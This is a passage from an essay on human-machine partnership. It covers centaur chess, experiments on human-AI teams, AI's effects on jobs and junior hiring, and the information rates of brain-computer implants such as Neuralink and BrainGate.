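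Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team could also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The lesson became famous, but it rests on one event, and ZackS did not dominate later freestyle tournaments. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the team finished 54th of 112 in a qualifying tournament in June 2007. The rating list published the next month in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) put ZackS 33rd, with a score of 57.7 percent over 65 games. That is an impressive record for two amateurs, and it suggests that their method was good but that others soon had methods as good or better.

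### The engines improve

Hydra won the second tournament, in 2006, with a team behind it. But engines were also getting better at playing without teams. In the 2007 qualifier, about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically. The engine Rybka, running on 32 processors under the name Mission Control, came first. Five of the ten finalists had relied on engines alone.

In the final three weeks later, Mission Control came sixth, behind four entrants described as centaurs by Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the events. Its first game shows how a person could still help. The opposing team steered it into a fashionable opening, then played a fairly new move that was missing from Mission Control's stored library of openings. Mission Control kept playing quickly when it needed to calculate. An engine searches only a limited number of moves ahead, and the team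 was preparing a sacrifice just beyond that limit, which players call the horizon. By the time Mission Control's search reached the sacrifice, its position was lost.

However, the label "centaur" overstated the human share. The fourth-placed entrant intervened in only two of his nine games and let the engine play the rest. Nickel credits his result partly to a strong library of openings, which is also a human contribution, but one he could make before the tournament began.

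*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares the quality of moves instead of results. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and almost as many by engines in ordinary computer events. Freestyle entrants gave 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often. But by two measures, their average mistake was slightly larger than the engines'. So even in the years when teams were winning tournaments, whether they played better than engines depended on the measure used.

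By 2014, centaurs (a person and a chess engine playing together) had only a small advantage over engines alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports on a tournament in which 30 invited players could choose before each round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played engines in 96 games, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for about 56 percent of the points. They had played White, which moves first, more often than the engines had. If both sides had played White equally often and scored at the same rates with each color, the centaurs would have had about 54 percent.

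Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concludes that their advantage came mainly from choosing openings and almost vanished when the opening gave them no edge. They had no advantage over a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on very powerful computers. In 30 games against it they won four, lost four and drew the rest, so their whole lead came from games against other engines.

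In 2014 people still helped by dividing up the thinking time, comparing engines that disagreed and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. But they also entered moves wrongly, used up time and interrupted calculations that would have found the right move. Trusting the engines too much could also mean missing a win. In one game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it as only a draw, and he chose a quiet endgame that was drawn. His opponent, who was running a different engine, noticed the winning move while Günes was thinking. In later tests, one popular engine took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the check was better, while another found the win in three minutes. Günes might have won if he had compared more engines.

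### A championship with two wins

Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, because players have days to think about a move and may use engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, when players relied on books. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses. One of his wins came from a clerical error. He writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

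As late as 2017, Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence chess champion with a new move that he had thought of himself and then confirmed with a computer. Engines that use neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, have since made such finds much rarer. In the world final, he tried to exploit a small advantage by maneuvering behind a fixed wall of pawns, with a plan that ran further ahead than the engines searched. He needed 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance. He believed he could force another, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would normally let his opponent claim a draw. The game ended in a draw.

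All the leading players in these events have engines, so their draws don't directly compare a pair with an engine alone. They show that one careful person with an engine can rarely beat another. Some players think people still contribute. In a LessWrong discussion, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player argues that people can find mistakes in opening books that computers don't easily spot, and lead opponents into them. The player concedes that this takes a lot of time and that teams are much slower than an engine. In 2023 Edwards saw slow maneuvering as perhaps the main hope left for the human player.

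### When does it help to overrule a machine?

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person checks its answers and overrides 100 of them. If the machine was right in 60 of those 100 cases, the person is right in another 30, and both are wrong in the other 10, the pair loses 60 correct answers and gains 30, so it gets 870 right. If instead the machine was right in 30, the person is right in another 50, and both are wrong in the other 20, the pair gets 920 right.

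The pair beats the machine only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where she overrides it. Her accuracy over all 1,000 cases does not determine this. Someone who would get only 700 right on her own can still improve the result if she overrides the machine in cases she judges better than it does.

She can notice where the machine is unreliable and still make the result worse by overriding it. In the example that ends at 870, the machine was right in 60 percent of the cases she overrode, compared with 90 percent overall. She had picked out cases that were unusually hard for the machine, but she was right even less often than it was on them.

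Her job gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose it is now right in 990 cases and wrong in only 10. If she still overrides 100 cases, she replaces at least 90 correct answers with wrong ones. Even if she corrected all 10 mistakes, the pair would be right in only 910 cases, far fewer than the machine alone. To be useful, she would have to override it very rarely and choose almost perfectly, and she could gain at most 10 cases. If she never overrode it, she would do no harm, but the pair would be no more accurate than the machine and probably slower.

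This is roughly what happened in chess. In 2005 Cramton and Stephen knew enough about their engines' weaknesses to correctly reject a recommendation. As the engines improved, they made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones were harder to find.

### Experiments in other kinds of work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. The participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small tasks online. Most of the AI systems predated today's chatbots.

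Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the three researchers converted the differences into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, and combined 370 such comparisons. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever had done better.

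That average combined very different results. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that a machine can do as well or better. In most decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually chose the final answer.

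It mattered more which partner was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI alone, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments illustrates this especially well, because participants worked with equally accurate AI systems on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
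| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In 1,000 bird images, the AI would make about 270 mistakes, and adding a person would remove about 170 of them. With hotel reviews, people were barely better than guessing, and adding them to the AI reduced the number of correct answers by about 40 in 1,000. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That fits the arithmetic of overriding, but it counts against expecting the partnership to last as the machine keeps improving, since the experiments found the clearest gains where the machine alone did worse than the person alone.

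The average doesn't settle the value of human-machine teams in general, for two reasons. It compares each pair with whichever partner did better alone, but an employer often has to choose before knowing which that will be. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do without the other, and those might be the best cases for a partnership.

### Have chatbots changed the result?

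Creation tasks had looked promising in the 2024 analysis, and generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is well suited to them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using only experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 70 percent of those working without it. The pairs again did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This gap is larger than the earlier 0.23, but both estimates are uncertain and the experiments differ, so it doesn't show that pairs are getting worse.

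Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that an AI tool helps its user, but not that the two together outperform the AI alone. Leaving out the AI-alone test is reasonable where law or safety requires a human decision. If a doctor has to make the diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the software helps her get it right.

The new analysis also gives some support to Licklider's idea of dividing the work. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, the pairs did better measured against both people alone and the better partner. In the earlier set, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as the choice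 of task, so a proper test would keep the task and AI system the same and vary only how people and AI share the work.

A better division of labor could keep a partnership between a person and a machine useful for longer, because a person who is worse overall may still be better at one part of the job. But the most productive arrangement might be for the two to work mostly separately, unlike a merger, in which they would think as one system.

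Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used AI systems older than the best ones of late 2026. Newer systems could be better partners, but they will also do better alone, so a person and a machine together will have to do better than before to beat the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their results don't cover longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills.

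### AI does the paperwork of research

*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people and machines dividing research between them. The three researchers set the question and wrote the rules for including a study in advance. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, then did most of the rest. They followed citations to 15,495 records and selected 2,403 papers by title and abstract. They then read those papers, kept 420, and extracted the numbers. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so new studies enter the analysis without anyone starting over.

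This is close to the division of labor Licklider proposed, except that in *AutoAnalysis* the machine also does some of the judging. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, and had a second AI agent, built on a different family of models, check larger samples. They acknowledge that different models may make similar errors and that larger independent audits are needed. Without such audits, nobody can say whether the result is better than a team of people would have produced, or how much the human checks improved it.

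### How long might the interim last?

Licklider predicted an interim in which people and computers do best together, until computers do as well alone. Chess has already gone through most of a similar period. Kasparov first played with a computer partner in 1998, teams of people and computers still had a small lead over engines in 2014, and by 2023 Edwards thought there was little left for a person to do. If the interim in chess is over, it lasted between 16 and 25 years, not far from Licklider's guess of 15.

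Other fields may not follow the same schedule. The rules of chess never change and the aim is always to win, so an engine can play millions of practice games and learn from the results. In research, someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, and it may take years to find out whether an answer was any good. People may therefore remain useful there for much longer. The chess record shows that the period when people improve on the machine's play can end because engines leave them less and less to correct, without the machines becoming hostile or people becoming worse at the game.

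Advocates of a closer merger might reply that the centaurs lost partly because they were slow. The human players had to read a screen, compare engines and enter their moves by hand while the opposing engine used every second to calculate. A direct link to the computer could have saved them some of that time, but they would still have had to know which of their engines' suggestions to reject.

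## Does working with computers protect people's jobs?

Most people who fear being replaced by machines are afraid of losing their jobs. Optimists answer that machines will make workers more capable, so employers will value those workers more. In chess, people working with a machine only had to improve on its moves, but at work someone also has to pay for what the person and the machine produce. A worker can therefore lose her job even when she and the machine work well together.

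### Shovels and bulldozers

Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, was still explaining what he meant by "augmentation" long after his 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. He told an IBM symposium that most people thought of computers as a means of automation, such as working out and printing a company's telephone bills. By augmentation he meant giving people better ways to use their minds and senses. He said that a shovel and a bulldozer both augment the digger, since neither digs on its own, though the bulldozer augments him more and takes more training.

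But one bulldozer driver can do the work of many people with shovels. Engelbart's distinction concerns the relationship between a person and a tool, so the bulldozer counts as augmentation no matter how many other diggers lose their jobs. An economist would also ask how the bulldozer affects the demand for diggers and their pay.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a more hopeful point about the bulldozer in *The Turing Trap* (2022), observing that an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Economists call the worker and the bulldozer complements, because each makes the other more valuable. Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation creates complements by letting people do things they never could before, whereas automation copies what people already do, so the machine becomes a substitute for them. He thinks augmentation has been far more important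 for most of the past two centuries, and points out that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. But he adds that in the 40 years before the paper, average real wages fell for Americans with only a high school education.

### Why firms may prefer to imitate workers

Brynjolfsson named the Turing Trap after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. He argues that workers whom machines can imitate lose political power as well as wages, because nobody depends on what they know. A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, but if the owners later wanted to stop paying, the recipients would have little leverage and would be trapped, with no way to improve their position.

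He thinks researchers, managers and governments have reasons to favor imitation. Researchers know that a task is possible if people already do it. Managers can automate one task at a time and measure the savings without redesigning the business, and labor is almost every company's largest cost. US tax law also favors machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees pays no payroll tax.

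Brynjolfsson believes society loses when technology only automates existing jobs. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free clay pots, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He cites an estimate that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

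Brynjolfsson argues that firms may not choose augmentation even when it creates more value, because much of the benefit goes to someone else. A company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, and a company that lays people off doesn't pay for the damage to their families and towns. This is a good reason to expect more automation than would be best for everyone, though we can't infer from it how much more. He also concedes in a note that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice.

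### When output per worker doubles

Suppose AI doubles the output of each of 100 translators, and competition forces agencies to pass on the whole saving, so the price of a translation halves. The number of translators the agencies need depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. Since each translator now produces twice as much, the agencies need 100 × 2ᵉ / 2 translators.

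| Elasticity of demand | Translations sold (100 before) | Translators needed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 |

Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour. But demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before.

The calculation assumes that the price falls by half, which favors the translators. If agencies kept part of the saving and cut the price by only a quarter, an elasticity of 2 would leave work for 89 translators instead of 200. The calculation also assumes that every translation still needs a translator. If customers can get a good translation without one, higher demand creates no work for translators.

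A translator who learns to use AI sooner than her colleagues may be one of the 71 who stay, even though she can't control the elasticity of demand. Learning to use AI is therefore sensible for any one translator, but if all 100 did it, 29 would still have to leave.

### More code, but not as much more software

Software development is a good place to look for these effects because programmers leave a detailed record of their work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments in which AI assistants raised developers' output by 26 percent on average. Unlike today's AI agents, those assistants only completed lines of code or answered questions.

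In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and counted their commits, or saved changes to a project. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 percent. The cumulative gain over working without AI reached 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases.

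Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people, which hold back the rest just as the remaining 15 percent of Licklider's work would have. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This elasticity, unlike the elasticity of demand, measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is a poor replacement for the other. This is good evidence for the optimists that developers and AI are complements, at least for now. Developers would lose that protection if agents learned to do the remaining steps too.

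The evidence on demand is less encouraging. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People may not want much more software, although many apps were already free, so cheaper programming could not lower their price, and much software never appears in an app store.

Some organizations may not even get more code from AI tools. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study by Stray and colleagues of 703 code repositories over two years. They found no statistically significant rise in activity after AI tools became widely available, although the developers said they felt more productive. The developers could have been right, because a count of changes does not measure code quality or how frustrating the work is.

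Researchers also disagree about who benefits. The field experiments found larger gains for developers who were newer to their jobs. But a study in *Science* found that less experienced programmers used AI most while experienced ones got the productivity gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. If the second pattern is typical, using AI a lot won't necessarily make a beginner more attractive to employers.

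### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of the extent to which language models could do an occupation's tasks, and measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

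The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If each set had started with 1,000 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 890 and the other 1,100, a gap of 19 percent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and base pay changed little. Young workers' employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

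By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13 and 16 percent, but those estimates adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 percent. A study by HEC Paris and the Banque de France found a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 percent since late 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* by Bertheau (2026), one of the study's five authors.

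Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the American gap, and they give several reasons for caution. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed ones boomed during the pandemic and have since fallen by about 30 percentage points, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. National survey data for 2022 to 2024 also show a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed groups, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources do agree closely in professional, information and financial services.

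Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap, from 18 points to 9, but this result is harder to interpret. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects, and the adjustment would rightly remove that effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of the AI effect it is supposed to isolate.

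### Could remote work explain it?

Working from home might make employers reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. The jobs that suit remote work are also largely the jobs exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) rank occupations by each trait and calculate a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both, and janitors near the bottom.

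The researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested remote work and AI separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favors remote work as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

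In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the different data sources explain the disagreement, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online résumés and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market. Remote work and AI could each explain part of the gap. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that software could then take over.

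Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked US survey data for June to August 2026 and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers. This is compatible with the payroll results, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but found work in a shop counts as employed.

### Assisting the worker or doing the task

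If the optimists are right, jobs should hold up better where people use AI for help than where they hand tasks over to it. The Anthropic Economic Index provides some data on this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matches users' requests to the tasks of different occupations. Claude then labels each request "automative" if Claude substitutes for a person's work, "augmentative" if it complements that work, or neither.

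Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these labels with the payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automative use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Augmentative use had no clear association with employment growth in this group, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. These results partly support the distinction between assisting and delegating, but provide little evidence that assistance protects beginners.

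Delegating is already common in some kinds of work. The occupations with the highest automative shares each averaged 0.73 percent of all Claude conversations, compared with 0.05 percent for those with the lowest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public GitHub files named AGENTS.md and nearly 900,000 named CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. These files show that many programmers have tried delegating, but not how much of their work they delegate, and some of the projects may be inactive.

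The Index has similar limits. It covers one company's models, and it classifies the task rather than the job of the person asking, so a tenant's question about a lease could count as lawyers' work. A delegated task also doesn't necessarily mean a lost job. A lawyer who has Claude summarize a contract may spend the hour she saves with a client, or her firm may decide it needs fewer lawyers. Researchers would need to follow the same workers and firms before and after they adopt AI, and compare them with similar ones that don't, to find out which happens. Even then, they could miss new kinds of work, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their measures capture only partially.

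Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. That would help explain why experienced workers have fared better, and it fits Ball's view that AI depends on people's tacit knowledge. But experienced workers start as beginners, so if employers stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of the experienced workers whom AI complements best. Payroll data from the first few years can't show that shortage.

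## How much information can pass between a brain and a computer?

Chess players, students and programmers have worked with computers through screens, keyboards and mice. Musk founded Neuralink because he thinks that connection is too slow. An implant might speed it up, but by how much depends on both the implant and how much more information the brain has to send.

### From neurons to a cursor or a voice

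Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode very close to a neuron can pick up its spikes, and an implant with hundreds of electrodes can record many neurons at once. In the motor cortex, a neuron typically fires faster for movements in some directions than in others. A single neuron is too erratic to control a cursor, so a program called a decoder combines the activity of all the neurons it can detect. To train the decoder, the user imagines following a cursor that moves by itself, and the program learns which patterns of spikes go with which movements. It then estimates many times a second where the user wants the cursor to go. The user watches the cursor and corrects its course, as people do with a mouse.

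A speech implant does much the same with signals that normally go to the mouth, tongue and larynx. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*, a French report on Neuralink, describes how software matches these signals to phonemes, the smallest units of sound in a language, and assembles them into words. When the signals are ambiguous, a language model can favor the more likely sentence. A synthetic voice then reads the words aloud. Such a device decodes an attempt to speak, so the user must first choose some words.

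An implant has to record far more data than it sends. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares it to a police speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a license plate even though the billing department needs only the plate number, at 8 bits a character. Angle works for the implant maker Paradromics, so he has a reason to favor more electrodes. Still, his comparison explains why engineers might want thousands of electrodes to extract a few bits about what a person intends.

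### Why is it harder to write to the brain?

A decoder only has to recognize a pattern that the brain has already produced, while a device that writes to the brain has to produce a pattern that the brain can use. For most purposes, nobody knows what that pattern would be. Electrodes are also imprecise, because the current from one electrode excites many nearby neurons together, even if they do different things.

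Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve from the ear, have given many deaf people useful hearing, so sending information into the nervous system is possible. Vision has been harder. The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister wrote in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that after decades of work on retinal implants, all patients remained legally blind, though newer designs may do better. Angle accepts that spoken descriptions probably help a blind person more than an implant that produces 100 tiny flashes of light. Neuralink plans to stimulate the brain's visual areas directly. Its *Clinical Trials* web page for volunteers lists the vision trial as upcoming and describes a preclinical study in which a blind cat named Kaya received the visual implant.

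Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that enthusiasts who hope to download skills as well as sights and sounds misunderstand what a skill is. If a surgeon could copy the activity in one pianist's cortex into someone else's, it would work only if the pattern happened to fit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. A beginner on a bicycle likewise has to wobble, feel the wobble and correct it, because balance depends on the body and the bicycle as well as the brain. Jiang thinks stimulation might make practice more effective, and leaves open whether a device could someday write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

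Sending signals into the brain matters most for patients who have lost part of it. Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, describes Dr. G., an orthopedic surgeon who lost much of his language to a stroke. Today's speech implants help people whose brains still form the commands for speech but whose muscles no longer receive them. Dr. G. has lost part of the tissue that formed those commands, so an implant would have nothing there to read. Serruya suggests connecting the rest of his brain to an artificial substitute outside the skull, which would have to send signals in as well as take them out, though this is still only a proposal.

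### Counting bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 8 options takes 3 bits, and choosing one of 1,024 takes 10. Researchers usually test a cursor implant by having the user select targets on a grid, and they calculate the information rate as

log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*) / *t*

where *N* is the number of targets, *C* and *W* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with a delete key. The delete key adds no information, which leaves *N* − 1 useful targets. The user also has to press it once to undo each mistake, so every wrong selection cancels a correct one.

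With 1,025 targets, each selection conveys 10 bits. A user who makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute has 48 left after corrections. That is 480 bits a minute, or 8 bits a second.

The formula varies between papers. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* uses *N* in place of *N* − 1, and sets the rate to zero if failures outnumber successes. Using *N* makes a negligible difference with 1,025 targets, but with only two targets it gives 1 bit per selection, while *N* − 1 gives none. The grid also affects the rate, because smaller targets give more bits but are harder to hit.

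Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even for an ordinary mouse. Neuralink puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits a second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which scored each movement by its difficulty, the mouse averaged about 5 to 6 bits a second, and Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, averaged 0.3 to 0.5. Those two figures can be compared because they come from the same test, and they show that the mouse was at least ten times as fast.

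A cursor's bit rate can also overstate how fast its user communicates. Choosing one of 32 characters takes 5 bits, so a user with a 10-bit-per-second cursor could type two characters a second, or 24 words a minute. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, according to Zheng and Meister, so the user would be communicating only about 2 bits a second. Software that guesses the next word could speed up typing, because the user would no longer need 5 bits to choose each predictable letter.

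### Neuralink's trials

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* reports a 26th by June, though its only source is a post on X. Neuralink says several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second that people reach with a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits a second within his first week, and has used his cursor to feed himself and gesture with a robot. These are the company's own figures, and results from its best users don't show how well the average participant performs.

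The participants' reports are in some ways more impressive than the rates. Arbaugh had told Vance that he took in resources and gave nothing back. He now writes on Neuralink's trials page that he found work through the implant. Jon Noble, a former British paratrooper who is paralyzed from the neck down, wrote after 100 days with the implant that he already couldn't imagine life without it, according to Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026).

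In Neuralink's newer speech trial, VOICE, Kenneth Shock received his implant in January 2026. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Clubic calls him the trial's first participant, but Ta Nea calls him the second. He trained the decoder by speaking sentences aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally imagining them without moving. In a video that Neuralink released in March, a computer spoke his imagined sentences in a synthetic version of his voice. Clubic reports that the system took a few seconds to decode them and made some mistakes.

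In September Neuralink released another video, in which a participant told his partner "I love you". NDTV's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Brain Implant Helps Speech-Impaired Man Speak First Words* says that the implant does not restore speech through the mouth, and that the system is still investigational. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still pending. The videos show that the method can work, but a short clip cannot establish how many words a minute a user can produce in ordinary conversation, or how many of those words are wrong.

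### Casey Harrell's voice

*Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man with ALS*, in Scientific American, dates the first speech decoder for a paralyzed person to 2021. It had a vocabulary of 50 words. In August 2023 two academic groups reported decoders with vocabularies of 30,000 and 125,000 words. The one with the larger vocabulary reached 62 words a minute, but both got about one word in four wrong.

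The next system was much more accurate. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and whose speech had become unintelligible, received an implant through BrainGate, a group of academic trials. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that after 30 minutes of training, the system decoded 99.6 percent of his words correctly from a vocabulary of 50. After another 1.4 hours of training, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, its accuracy was 90.2 percent, and it later settled at 97.5 percent. If errors are random, a ten-word sentence has about a 6 percent chance of being entirely correct when one word in four is wrong, and about a 78 percent chance at 97.5 percent accuracy.

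Harrell talked with people for more than 248 hours over 32 weeks. He averaged 32 words a minute, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*. By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). He is one man, and others may do better or worse, but he has used the interface far more than any demonstration could allow.

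One can compare these implants with ordinary typing and speech by using Zheng and Meister's estimates of five characters per word and one bit per character. The figures below don't account for errors, so they overstate the 2023 implant's information rate.

| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Harrell's speech implant, in conversation | 32 | 2.7 |
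| Speech implant of 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13 |

Communication through an implant is still much slower than through a working body, although Neuralink says its best users have surpassed mouse performance in cursor control.

### Competing devices

In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a much higher rate than any of these: more than 200 bits a second, over 20 times the rate first reported for Neuralink's device. It also claims its device is orders of magnitude faster than Synchron's, which sits in a blood vessel instead of in the brain tissue. But Paradromics measured its rate before its clinical trials, using a test it had proposed itself. The figure is the hardware's capacity, and a person talking through the device might use only a small part of it.

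Other companies have so far implanted devices in very few people. ONWARD Medical, which is trying to restore movement after spinal cord injuries, has reported five implants, according to Neurotech Reports. Musk wants to produce Neuralink's device in high volume. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief that she takes this to mean hundreds of implants a year for now, moving toward the low thousands.

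Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to interact with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to communicate by ultrasound, which can travel deep into tissue. Ultrasound can already show brain activity indirectly by detecting changes in blood flow. But these changes lag behind the neurons' activity by a second or more, which would make conversation difficult. Molecules that let ultrasound detect or trigger neurons' activity directly could in principle avoid this delay, but they would have to reach the right cells, stay there safely and react within milliseconds.

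OpenAI joined Merge Labs' seed round in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes interfaces of "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI. It reports no results in people, which isn't surprising for a long-term research program, but without them nobody can yet say whether the method would carry more information than electrodes.

### Do people run at 10 bits a second?

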